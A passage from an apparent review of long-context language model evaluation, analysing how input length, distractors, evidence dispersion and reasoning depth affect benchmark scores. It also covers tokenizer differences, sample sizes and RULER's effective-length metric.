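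More evidence can also make a task easier. *LEAPS* has six tasks in which a model predicts something from past examples, such as a chess player's next move from a record of earlier games. A longer input contains more games by the same player, so a model that used them all should improve. Some models improved at moderate lengths before their scores fell, but most did not benefit from the extra examples. In the six tasks that involve tracking changes, such as the cup task, scores fell steadily between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, because each added change gives the model another chance to make a mistake.

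The same curve means different things for the two kinds of task. A flat line would be an excellent result on the cup task, but on the chess task it would mean that the model gained nothing from thousands of additional moves.

### Input length and the length needed to answer

Yang (2024), in *Retrieval or Holistic Understanding?*, separates two lengths that most benchmarks report as one. *L* is the length of the whole input, usually in sentences. *λ* is the length of the shortest unbroken stretch that is enough to answer the question. Yang also estimates how many such stretches the input contains, because a fact that appears ten times is easier to find than one that appears once. The method, called DOLCE, works in three steps:

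1. Cut many windows of different lengths out of the input.
2. Ask a model the question with only one window at a time, and let it reply that it doesn't know.
3. Find the values of *λ* and the number of stretches that best explain how often the model is right at each window length.

If the evidence is a single stretch that could be anywhere, a window of *C* sentences contains all of it with probability

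(*C* − *λ* + 1) / (*L* − *λ* + 1), provided that *C* is at least *λ*.

In an input of 1,000 sentences, a window of 100 has a 9.9% chance of containing a two-sentence stretch and a 5.4% chance of containing a 50-sentence one, and it can't contain a 150-sentence one. The chance of containing at least one stretch that fits goes up if there are several. The way success rises with window length therefore reveals both the length and the number of the stretches.

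Models also guess, remember answers from training, and make mistakes. In one of Yang's examples, a model sometimes answered correctly from a single sentence but kept giving some wrong answers until the windows had 20 sentences. The true *λ* is somewhere between these two lengths. To narrow it down, Yang assumes that some replies have nothing to do with the text and estimates from the data how often these are right, wrong or "I don't know". This avoids the BestAnswer formula's assumption that guesses are spread evenly over the options.

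Yang applied the method to 44 tasks from three sets of benchmarks, including LongBench. Depending on the task, up to 67% of the questions mainly required finding a short passage, and up to 90% required a large part of the text. For one science-fiction story, *λ* was one sentence for a question about a single word and the whole story for a question about the number of sentences.

The estimates depend partly on which model answers the questions. When Yang used PaLM 2-S instead of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the two models' rankings of questions by *λ* agreed only moderately, with a median correlation of 0.43.

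The method also treats scattered evidence as one long stretch. In LV-Eval's question about the film director's death, the two passages tend to move further apart as the program adds others, so *λ* grows with *L* although the amount of evidence stays the same. Goldman and colleagues would describe this as constant scope and rising dispersion. If the question needed only one passage, *λ* would not grow. Within a single benchmark, lengthening the text can therefore increase *λ* for some questions and not for others.

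### Do distractors belong to length?

Text that resembles the evidence can lower accuracy far more than other text. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) hid a numeric code among 20, 50 or 100 distractors. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the distractors were unrelated or were codes with a different label. It was between 0% and 7%, even with 20 distractors, when they repeated the wording of the evidence and changed only the number. In another test with a total of 50 distractors, failures followed the number of near-copies more closely than the length of the input. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) held length and task fixed for one Qwen model and found that denser distractors lowered its scores.

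Someone who wants to measure the effect of length would therefore keep the distractors constant, or use harmless ones. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Haystack Engineering*. In practice, a search program often picks the documents that make up a long input. It has to pick many to be sure of including the right ones, and some of the others look relevant but are not. A user who doubles the number of documents therefore adds more of these misleading distractors as well as more text. A test with harmless distractors would overstate how well the model will perform in use.

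Li and colleagues criticise LV-Eval and RULER for choosing distractors without regard to the question. The criticism holds for most of the text in both, but not for LV-Eval's confusing facts. Their own test fills the input with the Wikipedia articles that a search program ranks highest for the question. Search programs that match meaning produced harder distractors than those that match words, and reordering the results by the links between articles improved the models' results by up to 44%. The curve of score against length therefore depends on the search program as well as the model. Longer inputs in this test also include lower-ranked articles, which should on average be less like the evidence than the earlier ones.

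For some tasks, separating length from content makes little sense. When the task is to count every item on a list, for example, no item is a distractor. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores at several lengths for most of its tasks, but leaves one group at its original lengths because changing them would distort the tasks. Its code tests start at 32,000 tokens because a whole repository can't fit in less.

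Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, varied distractors and length in turn. They filled inputs of 128,000 tokens with a mix of harmless and hard passages. The hard ones were about the right topic but did not contain the answer. The first few hard passages caused most of the fall in accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, making the first 10% of the distractors hard caused 58% of the total fall. If every hard passage lowered accuracy equally, the figure would be 10%.

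If a benchmark's short inputs happen to contain no hard distractors and its longer ones contain a few, scores will drop sharply at the length where hard distractors first appear. The drop will look like the model's length limit, even though the distractors caused it.

Next, Gao and colleagues kept the share of hard passages fixed and shortened the inputs from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens. Accuracy rose by similar amounts whether the share was 20%, 50% or 80%. They describe this as the pure effect of length, but the number of hard passages also fell in each case. Comparing the longest input with 20% hard passages to the shortest with 80% is more convincing, because the two contain similar amounts of hard text, about 26,000 and 22,000 tokens. The models did better on the shorter one, so length, or the harmless text that comes with it, does seem to have an effect of its own.

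Distractors also lower some models' scores more than others'. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, used a test that takes text from old books and hides statements in it about who went where, with inputs of up to about 32,000 tokens. Cutting the inputs to a quarter of their length while keeping all the statements raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 32.5% to 42.9%. GPT-5.5's score rose only from 93.3% to 95.0%, since it was already near the maximum.

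Someone choosing between two models for 400,000-token case files should want a benchmark that leaves near misses in its inputs, because the files will contain similar names, dates and clauses. So should someone who wants to know at what length one model starts to fail on such files, although the answer may not hold for files with fewer near misses.

Someone deciding whether to shorten the files needs to know whether performance drops because of the total amount of text or because of lookalike passages. If total length is the cause, almost any cut that spares the evidence will help. If the lookalikes are the cause, the cut has to remove nearly all of them, because the first few account for most of the drop.

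## Experiments that separate length from other sources of difficulty

To isolate the effect of length, some studies take a question that models can already answer and surround it with increasing amounts of unrelated text. Others leave natural documents as they are, measure what else makes the questions hard, and adjust for it statistically. An experiment can also hold length fixed and make the task harder, which shows how much of the difficulty is unrelated to length.

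### The padding experiment in FLenQA

Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, ran an early padding experiment with a dataset called FLenQA. Each true-or-false question requires two facts to answer. In one example, the first paragraph says that Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton, the second says that Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker, and the question is whether Samantha Arnold is younger than Julian Barton. The names are random, so a model can't have learned the answer in training.

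FLenQA has 300 base questions in three tasks. Like LV-Eval and L-CiteEval, it keeps the question and the evidence the same while the surrounding text grows. The shortest inputs have about 250 tokens and little besides the two paragraphs and the question. Levy and colleagues then padded them to 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens with one of three kinds of text:

- copies of the two paragraphs, which add length but no information
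- paragraphs from other questions in the same task, leaving out any that mention the same people or places
- continuous text from books

They also varied where the two paragraphs stood. The paragraphs were either together at the start, middle or end, or apart at random positions.

The average accuracy of the five models tested, all from 2023, fell from 92% to 68%. Guessing gives 50% on these questions, and corrected for guessing, the scores fall from 84% to 36%. The corrected drop is somewhat too large, because some models more often gave no answer to longer inputs, which counted as wrong.

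Accuracy fell even when the padding consisted of copies of the evidence, although for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 it fell less than with irrelevant text. The models did not have to search through irrelevant text in these inputs, so this is some of the better early evidence that length by itself reduces accuracy.

For most models, adding text from books reduced performance more than adding paragraphs from the same task. Levy and colleagues had expected the opposite, and in other experiments near-copies of the evidence do cause most of the drop in performance. The paragraphs from the same task probably had less effect here because they never mentioned the people in the question, which made them easier to distinguish from the evidence they resembled.

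Asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy in most cases, but the gain grew with input length only for GPT-4. With longer inputs, models more often gave the answer before the reasoning or left necessary facts out of the reasoning. Both behaviors were associated with wrong answers.

These results are for models from 2023 and inputs that are very short by today's standards. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), training Phi-4 models to reason raised their FLenQA scores above GPT-4o's.

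### Padding without distraction

A model that fails on a padded question may have missed the evidence, or it may have found it but reasoned badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out the first explanation in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the evidence at the start of the input, the question at the end, and padding in between. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), programming (HumanEval), and adding three numbers from a list of 50.

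In a separate run, the model had to recite the evidence and the question, and any deviation counted as a failure. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU items perfectly, about as many as without padding. Its accuracy on the questions still fell by 24.2%. The model could find the evidence when asked to recite it, but it may not have done so when answering the questions.

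The padding in this first test was essays. Du and colleagues then made it less distracting in three steps:

1. They replaced the essays with blank space. With 30,000 whitespace tokens, Llama lost 48 points on the addition task.
2. They moved the blank space in front of the evidence, so that the evidence and the question were next to each other. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral-7B up to 17.
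3. They masked the padding. A language model computes each token from the earlier ones, and masking makes it ignore some of them. The evidence and the question kept the position numbers they would have had with the padding in place, so the model saw a short input with a large gap in its numbering.

Both models did worse with masked padding than with none:

| Task | Llama, no padding | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no padding | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
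|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Du and colleagues conclude that length alone hurts performance, even with perfect retrieval and no distraction. In their abstract, they report losses of 13.9% to 85% across five models.

That range doesn't describe the stronger models well. With 30,000 whitespace tokens, GPT-4o lost nothing on addition, 1.0 point on MMLU, 3.1 on HumanEval and 7.0 on GSM8K. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. Claude was the exception, falling from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU. Chance would give 25%, well above Claude's score, so Claude probably often failed to choose an option. The paper also lists identical scores for Claude on addition and HumanEval, which looks like a copying mistake.

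### A visible control for masked padding

If masking imitates harmless padding, leaving the same padding visible should lower accuracy at least as much. Liu (2026) tested this on small open models in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. The masking result replicated on MMLU, where two models lost 11 to 18 points with 30,000 masked tokens. But the prediction failed on a retrieval task, in which the model had to find a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" among random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 96% to 99% with the padding visible and 48% to 54% with it masked.

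Liu's explanation is that masking creates long gaps in the position numbers, which models never encounter in training. These gaps may therefore cause at least part of the loss that Du and colleagues measured.

Blank space has a similar problem. Qwen2.5-1.5B's MMLU scores with about 4,000 tokens of padding were:

| Padding | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1 |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5 |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9 |
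| Blank space | 36.0 |

Du and colleagues chose blank space as the least distracting padding, but it was by far the most harmful here. Long stretches of spaces are probably rare in training data. Liu did not test visible text on MMLU beyond 4,000 tokens, so ordinary padding may still harm reasoning at greater lengths.

Liu also gives a reason why ordinary padding might do little harm. A model divides its attention among the tokens in its input. If the evidence has attention score *s*\* and the other tokens have scores *s*ⱼ, the evidence gets the share

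*a*\* = e^(*s*\*) / (e^(*s*\*) + Σ e^(*s*ⱼ)).

Suppose 32,000 unrelated tokens each score 12 points below the evidence. Together they add only about 0.2 times the evidence's weight, so the evidence keeps 84% of the attention. Ten near-copies of the evidence that each score one point below it would add 3.7 times its weight and reduce its share to about 21%.

This share predicted the models' losses much better than length did. Most of the losses came from inputs with statements that gave the same river a different code. The result is less impressive because such questions have several equally good answers. At 32,000 tokens, the average input had about 50 conflicting codes, and nothing in the text marked one of them as correct. Accuracy of 11% to 21% on inputs like these is weak evidence of how well models handle real documents.

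### Ordinary text and newer models

*Reasoning Shift* padded each self-contained problem with 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, placed before the problem and labelled as old data. The table shows the results on 400 olympiad mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Change in reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8 | 80.3 | −14% |
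| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | −21% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | −43% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | −51% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | −32% |

All five models lost between 2.5 and 9.8 points of accuracy. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the loss ranged from zero for Gemini to 20.7 points for gpt-oss. Padding with mathematical lemmas and proofs instead of Shakespeare gave almost the same results for the two models tested, so the subject of the padding seems to matter little.

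Shorter reasoning may explain some of the loss, but probably not all of it. The researchers trained a small Olmo model to reason for about as long with padding as without. Its accuracy on another set of mathematics problems still fell from 96.1% to 93.8% when they added 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare.

This is stronger evidence than the tests with blank space or masking provide, because the models read ordinary text that they did not need to solve the problems. The padding is still unlike what most users send.

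Arjmandi did the opposite and shortened long inputs. In one benchmark, GraphWalks, a model has to follow links through a long list of connections. Cutting the inputs to a quarter of their length, while keeping every connection the answer depended on, made no significant difference to the results of any of the four models. Shorter inputs helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 on text from old books, but this result shows that the benefit doesn't extend to every task.

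Scores depend heavily on which text is cut. When Arjmandi cut three-quarters of the text from the middle of each old-book input without checking what was there, GPT-5.5's score fell from 92.1% to 30.8%. Fewer than 1% of the shortened inputs still contained all the necessary facts. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that models need long inputs to do well.

Length can also grow because there is more work to do. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) found that scores fall as the number of small tasks in a prompt rises. Padding each task from about 136 to 326 tokens made little difference to scores, so length alone is unlikely to explain the fall.

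### How LURCH measures difficulty in natural documents

Qin and colleagues used natural documents at their original length. Their benchmark, LURCH, has 6,550 English questions from 17 sources, including parts of LongBench v2, LongBench Pro and LV-Eval, with contexts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. The evidence for each question is marked. Where a source had no such markings, one Gemini model selected passages, and the team kept the question only if another Gemini model answered it correctly three times from those passages alone.

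The markings let them turn Goldman and colleagues' ideas of scope and dispersion into formulas. If a context has *L* tokens, *S* of them are evidence, and the stretch from the first evidence token to the last has *H* tokens, then

scope = *S* / *L*

dispersion = (*H* − *S*) / (*L* − *S*).

Scope is the share of the context that is evidence. Dispersion is the share of the remaining text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. Suppose a document of 100,000 tokens has two evidence passages of 300 tokens each. Its scope is 0.6%. Its dispersion is 400 / 99,400, or about 0.4%, if 400 tokens separate the passages, and about 60% if 60,000 tokens separate them.

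The third property, reasoning depth, is the number of steps in the longest chain from the evidence to the answer. To say which of the films *Bichunmoo* and *Musa* came out first, a model has to look up two dates and compare them. Neither lookup depends on the other, so the longest chain is one lookup followed by the comparison, and the depth is two. A third film would require another lookup but would not increase the depth.

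The evidence is usually a tiny part of the context, with a median scope of 0.66%. About 65% of the questions have a depth of two or more.

### What the regression found

Qin and colleagues ran every question three times on GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B. They then fitted one equation to all the scores:

expected score = σ(α_task + α_model + β₁ · length + β₂ · scope + β₃ · dispersion + β₄ · depth)

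The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) keeps the result between 0 and 1. The two α terms account for some tasks being harder overall and some models being better overall. Each β describes how the score changes with one property while the others stay the same. All four properties are on a logarithmic scale.

The table shows the predicted change in score when a property rises from its 25th to its 75th percentile within a task.

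| Property | Change in score (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.66 | −2.49 to −0.83 |
| Scope | −2.14 | −3.07 to −1.20 |
| Dispersion | −1.10 | −1.84 to −0.36 |
| Depth | −1.60 | −2.35 to −0.85 |

The table's average understates the effect of depth, because eight of the 17 tasks have the same depth at the 25th and 75th percentiles and so add zero to it. In the other nine, an increase in depth from the 25th to the 75th percentile lowers scores by 3.02 points, compared with 2.12 for length.

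The effect of length also depends on how widely the evidence is dispersed. Longer contexts lower scores by 2.01 points when the evidence is widely dispersed and by 1.13 points when it is not. The difference of 0.88 points has a confidence interval of 0.32 to 1.45, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The abstract describes these results in much stronger terms, saying that performance "degrades sharply" with length when evidence is dispersed and stays "relatively stable" when it is localised. But a loss of two points is not sharp, and questions with localised evidence lost more than half that. Comparing the 25th and 75th percentiles leaves out the most extreme documents, where the losses may be larger. Even so, adding scope, dispersion and depth to an equation that already included task, model and length reduced its prediction error by only 0.58%.

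According to the abstract, questions that are fairly demanding in all three respects are also harder than questions that are extreme in only one. Scores were 5.4 points below average on the fairly demanding questions and 2.8 points below on the extreme ones. But the confidence intervals overlap widely, and Qin and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

### Why the regression cannot settle cause

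The regression in LURCH compares different questions about different documents, rather than the same document at different lengths, and it can adjust only for measured properties.

One unmeasured property is the number of passages that resemble the evidence. Suppose that length has no effect, each such passage lowers the score by two points, and a document at the 75th percentile of length has one more of them than a document at the 25th. The regression's estimated effect of length would then be a two-point drop. The estimate could also be too small if people tend to write simpler questions about very long documents.

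Depth is also hard to measure. Two language models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, each worked out the reasoning steps for every question. Their depth counts matched for only 65.6% of the questions and differed by one step for another 31.6%. A one-step difference is large when many questions have a depth of one or two. Random errors of this kind usually make a property look less important than it is, and they can shift some of its effect onto other properties that tend to occur with it. Qin and colleagues used Gemini's version after two people compared the models' work on 40 questions.

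The length coefficient measures the effect of longer input when scope is held fixed. Because scope is the share of the context that is evidence, doubling the length at a fixed scope also doubles the amount of evidence. Doubling the length with padding adds no evidence, so it halves scope. Lower scope goes with higher scores in this regression, so the equation predicts a smaller loss from padding than the length coefficient alone would give.

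Three of the four models scored lower when the evidence was broader, but Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 1.55 points higher.

### Harder tasks with the same number of tokens

In the harder tasks of Jain and Velingker's PredicateLongBench, released in July 2026, a model has to search a list of random strings for five neighbouring words in alphabetical order. All the inputs in the table are about 128,000 tokens long, and the models used their high reasoning setting.

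| Version of the task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the five words | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| With eight near misses scattered through the list | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| With the eight near misses grouped near the answer | 98 | 70 | 64 |
| Find the longest run in alphabetical order | 23 | 12 | 2 |

Each near miss is a run of five words with two in the wrong order. Scattering eight of them through the list reduced every model's score to almost zero, while grouping them near the answer did not lower scores. Jain and Velingker suggest that the group stands out from the rest of the list, which helps the model locate the answer. LURCH's formula would not reflect this difference if only the five correct words counted as evidence, because those words form one unbroken passage in both versions.

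Another test used shorter words, so that 60,000 fit into the same number of tokens as the usual 26,000. GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10%. More words mean more places to check and more accidental near misses. Any four random words have a 1 in 24 chance of being in alphabetical order, so the 26,000-word list has roughly 1,100 such runs and the 60,000-word list has about 2,500.

The output limit causes part of these drops. Most failures happened because a model ran out of output tokens before answering. GPT-5.4 scored 62% on the basic task with 16,000 output tokens and 92% with 128,000. Raising the limit also improved scores on the harder versions, but they remained lower than on the basic task.

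These results can't show whether length matters, because the length stayed the same.

### Weighing padding experiments against regressions

A padding experiment keeps the question and the evidence fixed, so a drop in score has to come from the added text. But users rarely send thousands of blank spaces or put Shakespeare in front of a mathematics problem, and Liu's results show that odd padding can lower scores far more than ordinary text of the same length. The regression avoids this problem by using financial reports, novels and scientific papers, but its estimate of the effect of length also includes the effects of any unmeasured factors that grow with length.

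Several models lost 5 to 10 points on the olympiad problems when the researchers added Shakespeare, while length lowered scores by less than two points in LURCH. This may be because the padding experiments compare a long input with a very short one, whereas every document in LURCH has at least 32,000 tokens. Du and colleagues found that much of the loss occurred within the first 7,000 tokens. If the same is true of newer models, LURCH would not measure that part of the loss.

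The padding experiments are therefore better evidence that extra text can make a model fail a question it could otherwise answer. *Reasoning Shift*, which used ordinary text and recent models, is the most convincing. For long natural documents, the regression suggests that length is one of several influences of similar size, though the estimates could change if someone also measured near misses.

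Qin and colleagues propose varying the surrounding text while holding the evidence and the reasoning fixed. LURCH already has the annotations this would require. A tester could ask each question with only its evidence, then ask the same question again as more of the original document is added back. Every version would be natural text about the same subject. Near misses would still accumulate as the document grew, so the tester would have to count them or remove them in a separate run.

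## Comparing models from scores at several lengths

Most people choosing a model will compare published scores rather than run a padding experiment or fit a regression. But two scores with the same length label may not be comparable. The testers may have counted tokens differently, used different rules for inputs that didn't fit, or tested very different numbers of items. One score may also cover only the labeled length, while the other covers every length up to it.

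### What the length label counts

LongBench Pro uses Qwen's tokenizer, so its length labels match neither LV-Eval's word counts nor Ada-LEval's GPT-4 tokens. The unit can change which bin a document falls into. A report of 100,000 English words has about 133,000 tokens at the average rate. LongBench v2, which counts words, would put it in the medium bin, well below that bin's upper limit. A benchmark that divides its items at 128,000 tokens would put it in the upper bin. A tokenizer that produces 10% fewer tokens would reduce the count to 120,000 and move the report to the lower bin.

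*Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* measured LongBench v2's documents with each model's own tokenizer, which gave the two models different sets of questions in each length range. Qwen2.5-7B had 66 questions at 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and 65 at 64,000 to 128,000, while Olmo3-7B had 71 and 67. For this reason, the paper compared training methods within each model and did not compare the models with each other.

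Chen, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *LongLeader*, counted every text with Llama 2's tokenizer. They chose it for its low compression, which means that it splits a text into relatively many tokens. A text that fits a limit of 32,000 tokens by Llama 2's count should therefore fit by most other models' counts too. (The paper has this the wrong way round and says that Llama 2's count does not exceed the others.)

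In the longest bins, the tokenizer can determine whether an item fits in a model's context window. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, some items in the longest bin of OpenAI's MRCR test exceeded the one million tokens available to Anthropic's customers. Anthropic used an internal setting to run those items and reported 78.3% for the whole bin. The score on the items that fit was within one point of that, so the tokenizer made little difference, but customers could not have reproduced the published figure.

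### Inputs that do not fit

When testers cut the middle out of a document that is too long for a model, the amount they cut depends on the model's context window and on how many tokens they reserve for the reply. In LongBench Pro, Chen and colleagues reserved 1,000 tokens for replies without reasoning. For replies with reasoning, they reserved 32,000 tokens for models with a 256,000-token window and 8,000 for models with smaller windows. The table shows how much of a 256,000-token document is left after the cut.

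| Context window | Reasoning | Tokens left for the input | Share of the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | Off | 127,000 | 50% |
| 128,000 | On | 120,000 | 47% |
| 256,000 | Off | 255,000 | Almost 100% |
| 256,000 | On | 224,000 | 88% |
| 1,000,000 | Either | No cut needed | 100% |

Turning on reasoning leaves room for 31,000 fewer tokens of the document in a 256,000-token window. The longest documents in the top bin have about 307,000 tokens, so only 73% of each fits with reasoning on. A comparison of a model's scores with and without reasoning in this bin therefore also compares two different inputs.

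Cutting documents to fit each model's window can reverse the order of two models. Suppose that model A has a 128,000-token window and answers 70% of questions when the evidence is in its input, while model B has a 256,000-token window and answers 50%. Both are reasoning models, each question needs one passage from a random place in the document, and neither model can answer without it. On documents of 128,000 tokens, A keeps 94% of the text and leads by about 66% to 50%. On documents of 256,000 tokens, B leads by about 44% to 33%. A is better at using the text it receives at both lengths, so its lower score in the top bin mostly reflects its smaller window.

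### How many items a score rests on

If a model answers half of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*). That is 7.1 percentage points for the 50 items on which Wang and colleagues tested commercial models at Ada-LEval's longest lengths. It is 4.8 points for the 108 questions in LongBench v2's long bin and 3.2 points for the 250 items at each length of LongBench Pro. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, so a score of 50% on 50 items is compatible with a true accuracy from 36% to 64%.

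These standard errors are the largest for each sample size. At 90% accuracy, the standard error for 108 questions is 2.9 points. Partial credit, which LongBench Pro gives on many tasks, usually reduces it too, as does comparing two models on the same questions.

With small samples, scores can rise or fall between lengths by chance. *Randomized YaRN* used only 26 to 31 MRCR items in each bin. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.5% at 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, 46.5% at 16,000 to 32,000, and 16.5% at 32,000 to 64,000. The standard error of the ten-point rise could be as high as 12.7 points, so the rise is no reason to think that the model does better on longer conversations. The 30-point fall after it is more than twice its standard error and is probably real.

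More items would help, but long ones are expensive. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) lists a price of $2.00 per million input tokens for the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. At that price, and leaving out the cost of the replies, one run costs:

| Items | Standard error at 50% | 8,000 tokens each | 128,000 tokens each | 1,000,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | $0.80 | $13 | $100 |
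| 108 | 4.8 points | $1.73 | $28 | $216 |
| 250 | 3.2 points | $4 | $64 | $500 |
| 6,500 | 0.6 points | $104 | $1,664 | $13,000 |

The last row matches the size of RULER, which has 13 tasks of 500 items each at every length. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, so it costs four times as much. The longest items account for the largest share of the cost even when every length has the same number of items. One pass through LongBench Pro takes about 126 million input tokens, half of them from the 250 items at 256,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues ran the benchmark three times on each of 46 models, which would cost about $750 per model at this price.

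A laboratory can easily afford to test its own model at several lengths. A university group with many models to test could save money in an obvious way by using fewer items at the longest lengths, but the scores at those lengths would then be the least certain.

### RULER's effective length

Effective length reduces a whole curve to one number. Hsieh and colleagues applied their 85.6% threshold to each model's average accuracy over RULER's 13 tasks. The threshold was a weak model's result on inputs that just filled its window, and the researchers took it as a mark of satisfactory performance. These are 12 of the 17 models they tested in 2024:

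| Model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Claimed length | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.7 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 94.4 | 1M | >128K |
| GPT-4 | 96.6 | 96.3 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 87.0 | 81.2 | 128K | 64K |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 94.8 | 88.4 | 66.6 | 128K | 64K |
| GLM4 9B | 94.7 | 92.8 | 92.1 | 89.9 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 1M | 64K |
| Qwen2 72B | 96.9 | 96.1 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 79.8 | 53.7 | 128K | 32K |
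| Command-R-plus | 95.6 | 95.2 | 94.2 | 92.0 | 84.3 | 63.1 | 128K | 32K |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.5 | 93.8 | 91.6 | 87.4 | 84.7 | 77.0 | 128K | 32K |
| Yi 34B | 93.3 | 92.2 | 91.3 | 87.5 | 83.2 | 77.3 | 200K | 32K |
| Phi3-medium | 93.3 | 93.2 | 91.1 | 86.8 | 78.6 | 46.1 | 128K | 32K |
| GradientAI Llama3 70B | 95.1 | 94.4 | 90.8 | 85.4 | 80.9 | 72.1 | 1M | 16K |
| Together 7B | 88.2 | 81.1 | 69.4 | 63.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32K | 4K |
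| LWM 7B | 82.3 | 78.4 | 73.7 | 69.1 | 68.1 | 65.0 | 1M | <4K |

Effective length is a good way to spot overstated context windows. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro scored above the threshold at every length tested, and GradientAI's model had an effective length of 16,000 tokens despite a claimed context window of one million.

Effective length works less well for ranking models. Llama 3.1 70B has an effective length of 64,000 tokens and the 8B model only 32,000, yet at 128,000 tokens the 8B model scores 77.0% and the 70B model 66.6%. Someone who used effective length to choose between them for inputs of that length would pick the lower-scoring model. GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and GLM4 have the same effective length, but their scores at 128,000 tokens range from 66.6% to 83.1%.

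The trouble comes partly from the tested lengths, which double each time. An effective length of 64,000 means the score fell below the threshold between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. If scores fall in a straight line over each doubling, the 70B model crossed the threshold at about 70,000 tokens and the 8B model at about 51,000. The first length is 1.4 times the second, while the 70B model's effective length is twice the 8B model's. GradientAI's model missed the threshold at 32,000 tokens by 0.2 points, which is less than the standard error of about 0.4 points on 6,500 items. By the same estimate, it crossed at about 31,000 tokens, almost double its effective length of 16,000. RULER generates its test items, so a tester could check these estimates by making items at the lengths in between.

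The threshold itself matters more. The table shows the effective lengths that the same scores would give with other thresholds.

| Threshold | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | GradientAI 70B | Yi 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32K | 32K | 16K | 16K | 16K |
| 85.6% | 64K | 64K | 32K | 16K | 32K |
| 80% | 128K | 64K | 64K | 64K | 64K |
| 75% | 128K | 64K | 128K | 64K | 128K |

Lowering the threshold from 85.6% to 80% quadruples GradientAI's effective length but doesn't change the 70B Llama's. At a threshold of 75%, the 8B Llama has twice the effective length of the 70B model. None of these thresholds is right for every use. Someone who needs nine correct answers out of ten should use 90%, although a model that scores 90% on RULER may be less accurate on other tasks.

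Chen and colleagues use the term "effective length" without setting a threshold. They argue that it often falls short of claimed length, and give MiniMax-Text-01 as an example. The model has a claimed window of four million tokens but scored only 45.00 on LongBench Pro, which they say was behind most models with a 128,000-token window. In their results, however, only nine of the 25 models with a 128,000-token window scored higher. In any case, a low average does not show that a model's effective length is short, because the model may have done badly at every length.

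### Averages that favour long or short inputs

Hsieh and colleagues recognised that a threshold hides a lot, and ranked the models by two weighted averages instead. One gives the six lengths weights of 1 to 6, so that the longest counts most, and the other reverses the weights. The researchers meant them to represent users with mostly long and mostly short inputs. For Qwen2 72B, the first average is

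(1 × 96.9 + 2 × 96.1 + 3 × 94.9 + 4 × 94.1 + 5 × 79.8 + 6 × 53.7) / 21 = 79.6,

which puts it in ninth place. With the weights reversed, it scores 92.3 and comes fourth.

| Model | Equal weights | Long inputs count most | Short inputs count most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.6 | 89.0 (2nd) | 94.1 (2nd) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.6 | 85.5 (4th) | 93.7 (3rd) |
| Qwen2 72B | 85.9 | 79.6 (9th) | 92.3 (4th) |
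| GLM4 9B | 89.9 | 88.0 (3rd) | 91.7 (6th) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.3 | 85.4 (5th) | 91.3 (7th) |
| Yi 34B | 87.5 | 84.8 (6th) | 90.1 (10th) |

Even the first average penalizes models fairly lightly for failing at the longest length, because inputs of 128,000 tokens get 29% of the weight. If each length were weighted by its number of tokens, those inputs would get 51%, and the 8B Llama would lead the 70B model by 82.0 to 78.9 instead of trailing by 0.1.

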